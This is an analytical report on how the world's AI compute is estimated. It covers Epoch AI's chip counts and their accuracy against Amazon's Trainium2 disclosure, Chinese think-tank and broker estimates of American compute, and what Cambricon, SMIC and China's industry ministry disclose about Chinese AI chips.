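The five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including custom chips, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's newsletter gives about two-thirds for the same five companies, so their share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

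Anthropic will own some of the TPUs made in 2026, having ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom. Broadcom spoke of delivering 1 gigawatt this year, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production.

About a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no named owner. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so that quarter is at least 3 million H100e. That is more than seven times the 400,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Chinese customers have bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

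Dozens of neoclouds may own most of the unassigned chips. Other owners include research laboratories, companies that run their own AI systems, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Nvidia says these projects made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025 and were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

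Most of the remainder is therefore probably US-aligned, but nobody can confirm this company by company. The remainder probably also includes any smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's largest customers did not resell chips to China.

### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI began with five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and later added Cambricon, a Chinese company. It thinks all other designers combined probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. That could still be about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or around three times its estimate of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025.

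Some of these companies disclose very little. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models far slower than an H100. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, and Epoch AI doubts it reached the target.

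Epoch AI also reasons that it would have heard more about any other company that had reached AMD's scale. This reasoning is fair for companies that need to attract customers, but it wouldn't hold for a chip maker that supplied one secretive buyer.

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards and car chips out of its count, but these bring in only about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue and are poorly suited to large AI workloads.

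Epoch AI doesn't subtract broken and retired chips, but they hardly affect the total. Its January 2026 table lists about 700,000 A100s sold in 2022, equal to 221,000 H100e. If their owners had scrapped every one, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by about 1%.

Chips that have been sold but aren't running yet matter much more. They amount to 4 million H100e, a fifth of everything sold, and a longer lag between sale and use would raise that number. Installation alone can take weeks or months after the final buyer receives the server. The sales total already excludes Nvidia's own unsold or undelivered stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

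Counts in H100e also leave out some of the growth. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### The Trainium2 test

Amazon's Trainium2 is the best test of Epoch AI's accuracy, because Epoch AI published its estimate a few weeks before Amazon published a figure. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated a total of 2.5 million chips, and wrote in its database that it was "relatively confident" that shipments in 2024 and 2025 had exceeded 2 million. On February 5, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", which means Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

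No seller reports revenue for Trainium2, so Epoch AI had started from data centers. Its later description of the method has three steps:

1. **Count the chips at known sites.** Amazon runs two large data centers for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, as part of what it calls Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million in total.
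2. **Add Anthropic's other Trainium2 chips.** Epoch AI assumes that the two sites hold 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses.
3. **Add everyone else's.** It assumes that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips.

The total is the number in step 1 divided by both shares. It depends heavily on which shares an analyst picks:

| Sites' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all chips | Total Trainium2 |
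|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 2.5 million |
| 77.5% | 75% | 1.8 million |
| 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |

The January estimate matches the lowest shares in these ranges, and Amazon's figure nearly matches the highest. If the site counts are right, the two data centers held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, while the January estimate had in effect assumed 41%. Epoch AI knew that Anthropic was the only large outside customer, but from this it could infer only that Anthropic's share was large.

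The site counts could also be wrong. If the Indiana site had only 500,000 chips at the end of 2025, the middle shares would give 1.4 million, which matches Amazon's figure. But Amazon had said that the site already had nearly 500,000 in October and that it planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year. The shares therefore seem more likely to be wrong than the site counts, though Amazon's total isn't enough to confirm this.

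Ambiguous wording explains little of the gap. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Amazon said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call. Epoch AI suggests allowing an error of about 10% for such ambiguities, but even if that raised the count to 1.54 million, the January estimate would be more than 60% too high.

Supply chain evidence would have given a more accurate count. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. Combined with Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 million chips for 2025, this implies about 1.38 million over the two years. Some of that accuracy is probably luck, since Morgan Stanley made its forecast early in 2025.

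The data-center evidence correctly showed that Amazon had at least about 1 million chips. The error came from extrapolating to chips at sites Epoch AI couldn't identify.

The mistake had little effect on the world total, because the extra 1.1 million chips were equivalent to about 740,000 H100e, or 5% of the 15 million in the first release. A similar mistake would matter far more in an estimate made without sales revenue figures for a country whose chips were mostly of this kind.

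### What one unit disclosure is worth

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia were much closer to the company's own figures, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Epoch AI divided audited revenue by a price known to within a factor of about 1.3. The Trainium2 estimate came from dividing an uncertain count by two uncertain shares, which together span a factor of 1.8.

Amazon's statement was therefore more useful to outsiders than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's later model, using only the data-center evidence, gives a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million Trainium2 chips. Allowing a 10% error around the figure in Amazon's earnings release gives a range of about 1.26 million to 1.54 million, which is four-fifths narrower.

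The two data centers make a total far below 1.4 million unlikely. But public evidence would probably not reveal an overstatement of 10% or 20%, so outsiders still have to trust Amazon for the exact figure.

A single total also doesn't show when the chips arrived. Epoch AI used a SemiAnalysis chart of quarterly production to estimate the timing, assigning about 300,000 chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half.

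Unit disclosures also go out of date quickly. If compute sales grow 2.5-fold each year, a perfect count from a year ago covers only 40% of today's stock. Amazon's figure doesn't include Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Amazon gave no number for it, and Epoch AI left the chip out of its February 2026 estimate.

### SemiAnalysis and Omdia

SemiAnalysis works largely from the supply chain, estimating component costs, server prices and how many chips pass through advanced packaging. Omdia estimates how many chips each large customer buys.

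Epoch AI publishes its code, so readers can change an input they doubt, but the research firms keep most of their models private. Epoch AI warns that its own data can't replace proprietary research, and says it relies heavily on the work these firms make public. For example, it had to read the Trainium production figures off an image of SemiAnalysis's chart.

The firms disagree most about Amazon's chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. The SemiAnalysis chart, scaled to Amazon's total for Trainium2, implies about 500,000 chips. The gap is smaller in computing power because most of the disputed chips are older models with about 30% of a Trainium2's speed.

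Omdia also seems to count fewer Nvidia chips than Epoch AI does. It estimated a combined 975,000 for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle in 2024. If those four accounted for 45% to 50% of Nvidia's sales, as Nvidia's remarks suggest, the total would be about 2 million to 2.2 million. Epoch AI's database has 2.7 million Hopper chips for that year. Epoch AI thinks Omdia's estimate, published in late 2024, may not have covered the whole year.

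Meta's purchase plans are a possible test of Omdia's figures. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 Omdia estimated. Meta never confirmed whether it reached 340,000, so the gap could be due to an error by Omdia or a change in Meta's plans.

### When agreement is not confirmation

If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both counted 7 million Nvidia GPUs, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes several of its Nvidia prices from SemiAnalysis. These include estimates for the H100 and for Blackwell racks. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of the discount that hyperscalers get. If both used a price that was 10% too high, both counts would be about 9% too low and would still agree.

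The same problem affects estimates of who owns the chips. Omdia is Epoch AI's only source for the number of Nvidia chips Oracle bought in 2024, and its main source for how AMD's sales divide between Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's figures for these buyers therefore provide little independent check on Omdia's. Bloomberg's and Omdia's estimates may also share a source, since analysts at both firms can draw on Nvidia's remarks about its customers.

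Evidence from outside this circle is a better check, and it includes unit disclosures, satellite images and, since October 2026, customs records. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an estimate, based on trade and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a similar American share. It put the United States at about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China at 15%. The agreement about the United States is more meaningful because the two results rest on different evidence. However, the newer estimate covers all AI chips by country, while the earlier study covers only the large machines its researchers could identify. China's lower share in the newer estimate could reflect faster growth elsewhere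 or simply this difference in coverage.

Customs records also show where chips are, not who owns them, so the American 72% is not the US-aligned share. Epoch AI uses the records to estimate each country's share of the world total, so they don't test the size of the total itself.

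## How Chinese analysts use Western company reports

Analysts in China can download the same American filings as Epoch AI. Chinese stockbrokers follow these filings closely, but mostly to decide which shares to buy, so their notes focus on dollar amounts. The most detailed official Chinese estimate of American computing power comes from a government think tank, which calculates it from server shipments and doesn't list company filings among its sources. Other Chinese publications largely reuse that estimate or Western ones.

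### How fast Nvidia's results reach Chinese readers

Nvidia released its latest results after the US stock market closed on November 17, 2026, just after 5:00 a.m. on November 18 in Beijing. A news flash, 新浪财经's *英伟达三季度营收1158亿美元* (2026), was online at 5:20. It included data-center revenue and the new customer categories, including the $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. At 5:52, the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) published *英伟达三季度数据中心营收超预期，盘后一度涨近4%* (2026), which compared data-center revenue with the $101.9 billion analysts had expected. Xinhua published its English report at 6:29.

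Chinese coverage also includes some of the qualifications in company reports. *英偉達盤後漲近4% Q3營收首破千億 本季指引再超預期創新高* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, notes that Nvidia's forecast again leaves out data-center compute revenue from China.

This speed shows that nothing keeps the figures from Chinese readers, but it is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing uses them to count chips. Xinhua's English service writes for foreigners, and its report devotes as much space to share buybacks and dividends as to the data-center business. The Chinese-language reports are for investors, who care whether Nvidia beat its forecast. A government estimating American compute would lose nothing by waiting a week for the figures.

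### What brokers take from the reports

Brokers' notes contain more of the information needed to count chips. Kaiyuan Securities (2026) published one on April 30, a day after Alphabet's quarterly report. The note lists cloud revenue of $20.0 billion, up 63%, and an order backlog of more than $462 billion, nearly double the previous quarter's. It also mentions that Alphabet had begun delivering TPU hardware to a group of customers.

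A week later, Guosen Securities (2026) reviewed the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Microsoft's spending had fallen 14.9% from the previous quarter to $31.9 billion, below the forecast of $35.3 billion. Guosen's analysts attributed the fall to normal swings in construction and the timing of finance leases, not to weaker demand.

Some notes also collect remarks about physical capacity. According to *海外科技公司2025Q3业绩总结* (2025), by the broker Southwest Securities (西南证券), Microsoft expected its total AI computing power to grow by more than 80% in 2025 and its data-center footprint to double within two years. Amazon said its cloud business had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027. Analysts need a starting figure to turn these growth rates into chip counts.

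A broker could use this material to estimate the number of chips with little extra work, since the only other inputs are the share of spending that goes to servers and a price per chip. But brokers write these notes for investors. Guosen's note compares spending with the return on invested capital, and Kaiyuan's belongs to a series that recommends makers of networking equipment. A national total isn't necessary for either purpose. Brokers may have such totals in their private models, and the Chinese government could buy or commission one.

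### CAICT's estimate, step by step

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, publishes national totals for computing power. Its blue book, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), came out in January 2025 with figures for 2023, measured in exaflops (EFlops), or billions of billions of operations per second, on 32-bit numbers.

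| 2023 | World total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power | 1,397 EFlops | 41% | 31% |
| Ordinary servers | 497 EFlops | 36% | 28% |
| AI servers | 875 EFlops | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputers | 25 EFlops | 54% | 20% |

For AI servers, which contain accelerator chips such as GPUs, the formula is:

AI computing power = sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped that year × average speed of an AI server that year)

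CAICT's estimate uses data from IDC, Gartner, TrendForce and other market research firms. Those firms may well draw on company accounts, but the estimate uses the accounts only indirectly.

1. **Shipments.** The world's suppliers shipped 1.18 million AI servers in 2023, of which China received about 330,000.
2. **Speed.** CAICT doesn't publish the average speeds, but its totals imply them. China's AI computing power grew 62% to 289 EFlops, an increase of about 111 EFlops. Spread over 330,000 servers, that is about 340 trillion operations per second each.
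3. **Service life.** CAICT counts six years of shipments and treats everything older as retired. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) explains that six years is the standard service life of a server.
4. **National shares.** The American share of 43% is about 376 EFlops, and the Chinese share of 33% is 289 EFlops.

Converting these figures to H100e requires an assumption, because CAICT rates AI servers on 16-bit numbers and converts to 32-bit without saying how. If it halves the 16-bit rate, an H100 counts as about 495 trillion operations per second. On that basis, the world had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2023, including 760,000 in the United States and 585,000 in China.

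The world total is plausible. Epoch AI estimates 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and dividing that by two years of 3.3-fold annual growth also gives about 1.8 million. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in Epoch AI's growth rate alone allows a range of 1.2 million to 2.7 million.

### Why the American share looks too low

CAICT's split between countries is much harder to accept. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, a ratio of nearly five to one, compared with 1.3 to one in CAICT's figures.

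CAICT's own numbers suggest one cause. The table below uses its shipment and market figures for 2023 and the speeds they imply.

| AI servers, 2023 | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Servers shipped | 330,000 | 850,000 |
| Sales | $9.4 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Sales per server | about $28,500 | about $44,200 |
| Implied speed per server, trillion operations per second | about 340 | about 365 |

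Buyers outside China paid 55% more per server, yet the implied speed of their servers is less than 10% higher. A possible explanation is that CAICT's averages hardly distinguish a server with one modest accelerator from a machine with eight H100s, which would reach nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second on the same scale. American cloud companies bought many of the large machines. China received 28% of the servers shipped in 2023 but only 20% by value. The sales and shipment figures may not cover exactly the same machines, and price is an imperfect guide to speed, so China's true share of computing power could be above 28% or below 20%.

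Light servers would also explain China's apparent lead in 2022. CAICT says the United States overtook China in AI computing power in 2023, so its earlier figures must have put China first. Working backwards from the growth rates gives China about 179 EFlops at the end of 2022, which is 39% of the world total and equals roughly 360,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure for all the A100s sold worldwide in 2022 is only 221,000. China could have had 360,000 H100e only if CAICT counted many weaker and older accelerators, which Epoch AI leaves out.

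Counting servers by location also lowers the American share. A server that Microsoft installs in Sweden presumably counts toward Europe's total, though it is part of US-aligned compute. The United States, Europe and Japan together have 60% of CAICT's total for all computing power, and that share leaves out American companies' servers in other countries.

The blue book was also out of date when it appeared, because it described the end of 2023 and the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled over the following year. CAICT expected the world's total computing power to pass 16,000 EFlops by 2030. In Epoch AI's newer and slower trend, quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. On that trend, the stock would reach about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026, which is already about 19,000 EFlops at the same conversion rate.

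Comparing editions does not help, because CAICT changed its method. It estimated 107 EFlops of AI computing power worldwide for 2020 by multiplying shipments of accelerator chips by their average speed. The later edition counts AI servers instead, so some of the apparent eightfold growth to 875 EFlops may come from the new method.

### Estimates that borrow from others

The data-center committee of the China Communications Industry Association published a longer comparison of countries, *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告* (2025). It takes its world total from CAICT, its AI chip market shares from the American broker Bernstein, and its figures for American capital spending from "public information".

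The figures become less accurate when the committee reuses them. The committee says China has 33% of the world's total computing power, but that is CAICT's share for AI servers; the share for all computing power is 31%. Its world overview puts Google's 2025 capital spending at about $75 billion, which was an early plan; the company spent $91 billion. Its chapter on the United States mentions an Amazon cluster in Oregon with 20,000 Trainium chips, while Amazon's site in Indiana had nearly 500,000 by October 2025.

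The *Global Computing Index* (2023), by IDC, Tsinghua University and the Chinese server maker Inspur, scores the computing power of 15 countries. The American score rose from 77 to 82 in 2022 because of heavy spending by the largest internet companies, while China's rose from 70 to 71. The scores can't be converted into numbers of chips, because they also cover factors such as efficiency and how widely industries use computing.

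All of these sources put the United States ahead, as do official statements. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), relays the government's own ranking. The Chinese and Western estimates disagree about the size of the lead.

### Chinese suppliers to American data centers

Some Chinese companies know about American data centers because they help equip them. Innolight and Eoptolink, both listed in Shenzhen, make optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light so servers can exchange data over glass fiber. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a subsidiary of Hon Hai listed in Shanghai, assembles servers. Other Chinese companies make the circuit boards.

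CMB International (2025), the investment banking arm of China Merchants Bank, links the module makers' prospects directly to American spending. It puts the combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at $230 billion in 2024 and $259 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and on that basis recommends buying Innolight's shares. An analyst studying American compute could work in the opposite direction, using the module makers' sales to estimate how many GPUs the modules connect.

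Chinese listing rules help because annual and half-yearly reports separate domestic from overseas revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a module maker earned $1 billion overseas in half a year at an average price of $500, which means it sold 2 million modules. Those modules would connect 800,000 GPUs if a data center needs 2.5 per GPU, but only 400,000 if it needs five. The analyst would then have to divide by the maker's market share and work out how many of the overseas modules went to American customers.

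Prices are another source of error. CMB International describes rising profit margins and a shift toward more expensive modules, so the makers' revenue has probably grown faster than the number of modules they sell.

A server assembler that buys GPUs and resells them inside its servers books their full price as revenue, while one that receives the GPUs from its customer books only a fee for its work. If a large customer switches from one arrangement to the other, the assembler's revenue can change severalfold even if it builds the same number of servers.

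The suppliers' public reports therefore add little to what Nvidia and the cloud companies publish. Their remarks about future orders may be more useful, because they cover equipment that hasn't reached a data center yet. The suppliers' private records would be far better evidence, because a supplier has to know how many units of each type a customer wants, by when, and often at which address.

### What officials and intelligence services can be shown to know

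Chinese officials receive Western reports on the chip industry in translations by CCID, another think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In September 2025 CCID issued 美国半导体行业协会's *2025年美国半导体产业现状* (2025), a Chinese version of the US Semiconductor Industry Association's annual report, two months after the original. In a note, the translators say they hope it will help the "relevant departments". In July CCID had also issued 贝尔费尔中心's *2025年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025), a translation of an index of national technological strength that Harvard's Belfer Center had published the month before. The Ministry of Commerce hosts copies of both translations.

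CCID's summary of the industry association's report covers the whole chip industry. It includes figures such as American companies' 50.4% share of the world market and the fall in the American share of manufacturing capacity from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. These figures don't show how many AI chips the United States has, so the translations show an interest in Western reports but don't provide a count of American compute.

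Outsiders can only infer how China's intelligence services use the same material. The services can read every filing that Epoch AI reads. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to cooperate with intelligence work, which gives the services a legal basis for asking a module maker or server assembler for its order book. None of the Chinese publications described above shows that the services have asked, or that they keep a count of American chips.

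It would be surprising if Chinese government analysts didn't estimate American compute from company reports, because a rough count takes little work. CAICT's blue book is therefore a poor guide to what the Chinese government believes about American compute. A ministry that wanted a better estimate could start by downloading Epoch AI's database.

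## What listed Chinese chip firms and official statistics disclose

At least one Chinese chip designer, Cambricon, publishes how many chips it makes and sells each year, which Nvidia doesn't regularly do. Cambricon is based in Beijing and listed in Shanghai, and it is small next to Huawei. China's industry ministry also publishes a national total of AI computing power but doesn't explain what the total measures.

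### Cambricon's unit figures

Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, has a table of quantities for "intelligent chips and boards":

| | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 127,673 | +409.84% |
| Sold | 117,436 | +201.57% |
| In stock at the end of the year | 857,057 | +0.63% |

The percentages imply 2024 figures of about 25,000 made and 38,900 sold. The table covers everything from data-center accelerators to small edge chips, which run AI in devices outside the data center. An analyst estimating the stock of computing power needs to count only the accelerators, and nearly all of those since 2024 have been one model, the Siyuan 590.

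Epoch AI separates the two kinds in four steps:

1. **Accelerators in 2024.** It assumes that all 25,042 chips made in 2024 were Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold them that year. Outside estimates range from 25,000 to 26,000.
2. **Edge chips in 2024.** The other 13,900 chips sold must then be edge chips. They brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan ($65) each.
3. **Edge chips in 2025.** Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
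4. **Accelerators in 2025.** Subtracting these from the 117,436 chips sold leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

Dividing Cambricon's data-center revenue by these counts gives an average price of about 46,600 yuan ($6,400) in 2024 and 58,800 yuan ($8,500) in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, probably the main buyer in 2024, got a discount for trying an unproven chip, and that demand rose after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Press reports from September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, so the result is plausible.

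### How good the count is

The first step is the weakest because it uses the number of chips made instead of the number sold. Cambricon's inventory gives this substitution some support. If the data-center line consisted almost entirely of the Siyuan 590, each one cost about 26,300 yuan to produce in 2025. At that cost, the 857,057 chips in stock would be worth 22.5 billion yuan, but Cambricon valued its whole inventory, including raw materials, at 4.9 billion. Nearly all the chips in stock must therefore be cheap edge chips. With so many on hand, Cambricon had little reason to make more in 2024.

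An error in the first step would barely change the 2025 figure. If Cambricon sold only 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, its edge chip sales that year would rise to 18,900 and their average price would fall to about 345 yuan. Edge sales in 2025 would then be 9,800 chips, leaving 107,600 Siyuan 590s, 2% below Epoch AI's figure. Even if Cambricon sold as many edge chips in 2025 as originally estimated for 2024, it would have sold 103,500 Siyuan 590s in 2025, and the number can't exceed 117,436. This range is much narrower than the one for Nvidia.

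The table shows that Cambricon made 10,237 more chips than it sold, but its inventory grew by only about 5,400. The other 4,900 or so, about 4% of the year's output, may have been scrapped, given away as samples or used by Cambricon itself.

Converting the count to H100e adds a larger error. Epoch AI uses a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes a Siyuan 590 equal to 0.26 H100e and the 2025 sales equal to about 28,700 H100e. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. AI chips usually perform twice as many operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so this figure would raise the chip's value to 0.35 H100e and the total to about 38,400. Outsiders are fairly certain how many chips Cambricon sold but not how fast they are, whereas for Nvidia they know each chip's speed precisely and have to estimate the number sold.

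Huawei publishes no unit figures, but Epoch AI estimates its 2025 output at 530,000 H100e. The Chinese designer with the clearest unit figures sold only about 5% to 7% as much computing power.

### Customers, costs and next year's supply

Cambricon's report also gives the gross margin for its data-center line, which was 55.2% in 2025. Analysts have to guess the same figure for Google's TPUs. The report divides the line's costs into materials, packaging and testing, and manufacturing. Packaging and testing cost 343 million yuan, or about 3,100 yuan per Siyuan 590.

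Its five largest customers accounted for 88.7% of revenue. The report states what four of them paid, and subtracting those amounts from the combined total gives the fifth:

| Customer | Paid in 2025 | Share of revenue | Siyuan 590s at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.70 billion yuan | 26% | 29,000 |
| Second | 1.40 billion yuan | 22% | 24,000 |
| Third (by subtraction) | 1.24 billion yuan | 19% | 21,000 |
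| Fourth | 0.76 billion yuan | 12% | 13,000 |
| Fifth | 0.65 billion yuan | 10% | 11,000 |

Cambricon does not name its top five customers, but it says that the third is a long-standing partner and the others are new. Its largest customer in 2024, which press reports widely take to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of that year's revenue. If that customer is still among the top five, it must be the third. As with Nvidia, though, a direct customer may be a server maker buying for someone else.

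Cambricon's chips are easier to locate than Nvidia's. Its revenue from outside mainland China was 67,082 yuan, slightly more than the price of one Siyuan 590.

Cambricon's purchases are a clue to its future output. It bought about 7.6 billion yuan of supplies in 2025, 2.6 times the cost of what it sold, and 55% of those supplies came from one unnamed supplier. Its inventory rose from 1.8 billion to 4.9 billion yuan, mainly because of raw materials. At the 2025 production cost, that inventory would cover at most about 190,000 Siyuan 590s. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report of a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, so Cambricon would have needed much more supply to reach it. Cambricon says materials have become more expensive, so its inventory has probably grown less in quantity than in value.

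### Why Cambricon publishes units, and what it can leave out

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) requires the unit table in annual reports. A company that earns more from goods than from services must give the quantities it made, sold and held in stock, and explain any change of 30% or more. American rules require no such table.

The requirement applies to broad industry categories, so Cambricon can put a $65 edge chip and an $8,500 accelerator in the same row. The table also appears only once a year. To estimate quarterly sales, Epoch AI spreads the annual count in proportion to quarterly revenue, which assumes a constant price within the year.

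Chinese companies can withhold state secrets under CSRC rules that took effect on July 1, 2025. The rules also let them delay or omit commercial secrets, such as core technology or business information about customers and suppliers, if publication could cause unfair competition or serious harm. In a periodic report, a company can use a code name, merge figures or remove the key detail. It has to record each omission and send the records to the regulator, so the Chinese government can find out what is missing but foreign readers can't.

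The legal requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that Cambricon will keep publishing its figures. If the authorities classified AI chip output as a state secret, the table could disappear from the next annual report without any change to the disclosure rules. Even now, the company might well leave out an order from the Chinese military.

### Other listed designers

Hygon, also listed in Shanghai, makes server processors and AI accelerators. Its *2025年年度报告* (2026) has a clean audit opinion, and the company's directors and senior managers guarantee that it is accurate and complete. As with AMD, an analyst must first estimate how much of Hygon's revenue comes from AI chips.

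Two more chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, joined Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies in December 2025, and a third, Biren, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moore Threads and MetaX both narrowed their losses in 2025, according to Feng's *Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon reports a $316M net profit in 2025*.

The Shanghai companies follow the same annual-report rules as Cambricon, so their output should become easier to track as they publish more reports. Moore Threads also sells graphics cards for gaming, so a unit figure that combined these with its AI chips would need a correction like the one Epoch AI makes for edge chips. Biren follows Hong Kong's rules, which don't require a table of quantities. Epoch AI's sales database doesn't cover any of the three.

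### What SMIC stopped reporting

SMIC, which is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong, makes chips for both Huawei and Cambricon. It used to break down its revenue by manufacturing process, as TSMC does, but it withdrew these figures in two stages.

According to DIGITIMES, SMIC stopped reporting its FinFET revenue separately in the second quarter of 2020. FinFET is the transistor design SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, including AI accelerators. SMIC's *2021 annual report* (2022) still charted revenue by process but combined FinFET with the older 28-nanometer process. In its results for the first quarter of 2022, SMIC stopped breaking down revenue by process.

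US export controls are a likely reason SMIC stopped reporting its advanced FinFET processes separately, since those figures would help Washington judge whether the controls were working. But the timing fits only partly, because SMIC stopped before December 2020, when the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

SMIC still publishes many company-wide figures. For the first quarter of 2022, Finet reports revenue of $1.84 billion, shipments of 1.84 million wafers and factories running at 100.4% of capacity. Gelonghui's *中芯國際(00981.HK)一季度淨利潤同比增長391.%至5.69億美元* (2022) adds monthly capacity of about 649,000 wafers and capital spending of $869 million.

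These totals are too large to reveal AI chip output. SMIC counts shipments in 8-inch wafer equivalents, and each 12-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, counts as 2.25 of them. If SMIC got 20 working Siyuan 590s from each 12-inch wafer, an illustrative figure, Cambricon's 2025 sales would need about 5,500 wafers, or 12,400 8-inch equivalents. That is less than 0.2% of what SMIC would ship in a year at its early 2022 pace. Huawei's output is much larger but would also be hard to pick out, because SMIC's total changes by far more from one quarter to the next. It grew by 7% in that early 2022 quarter.

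### The industry ministry's national total

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces how much "intelligent computing power" China has, measured in exaflops (EFlops). CAICT, the ministry's think tank, uses the same unit in its blue book. Its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) treats intelligent computing as one of three kinds of computing, alongside general computing and supercomputing.

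| Date | Intelligent computing power |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 EFlops |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFlops |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 EFlops |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFlops |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 EFlops |

The first figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), and the March 2026 figure from *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026). The ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives the end-2025 figure and the target. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives the June 2026 figure and year-on-year growth of 177%.

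The target looks cautious. Reaching it from the end of 2025 requires growth of about 44% a year, but the total grew by 37% in the first half of 2026 alone. At that pace, China would reach 9,800 EFlops before the end of 2028.

The ministry publishes its target, which is available in English in the Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). The ministry's totals are also much more recent than the blue book's. A reader in Washington thus gets an official figure for China's computing power several times a year.

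### Why the total doesn't convert into H100e

A number of operations per second means little without the length of the numbers involved. The ministry's plan gives the unit but not the precision. The same 2,185 EFlops could therefore represent very different numbers of chips:

| If the ministry counts | Speed of one H100, trillion operations per second | China's total in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 1.1 million H100e |
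| 16-bit operations | 990 | 2.2 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations, taken as half the 16-bit speed | 495 | 4.4 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations, at the chip's actual rating | about 67 | 33 million H100e |

The last row is impossible because it would give China most of the world's AI chips. The third row uses the conversion that CAICT's blue book seems to apply, and would put China at about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with known supply, since Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia's official sales to Chinese customers total only about 1.15 million by then.

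The choice between the 16-bit and 8-bit readings is harder. For the end of 2025, the 16-bit reading gives 1.6 million H100e, about 40% above Epoch AI's sum, and the 8-bit reading gives 0.8 million, about 30% below it. The 16-bit reading is more likely, because CAICT rates AI servers at 16-bit precision and Epoch AI's sum leaves out smuggled chips and those from smaller designers. But the 8-bit reading could still be right if many chips are in buildings that the ministry doesn't count.

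The pace of growth raises further doubts, because the total doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by 802 EFlops. If the total measures 16-bit performance, that increase equals about 810,000 H100e in six months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in all of 2025, and Nvidia's H20 sales to China had largely stopped by the second half. Smuggled chips could account for some of the difference. The ministry may also have started counting machines that were already running, or changed its definition.

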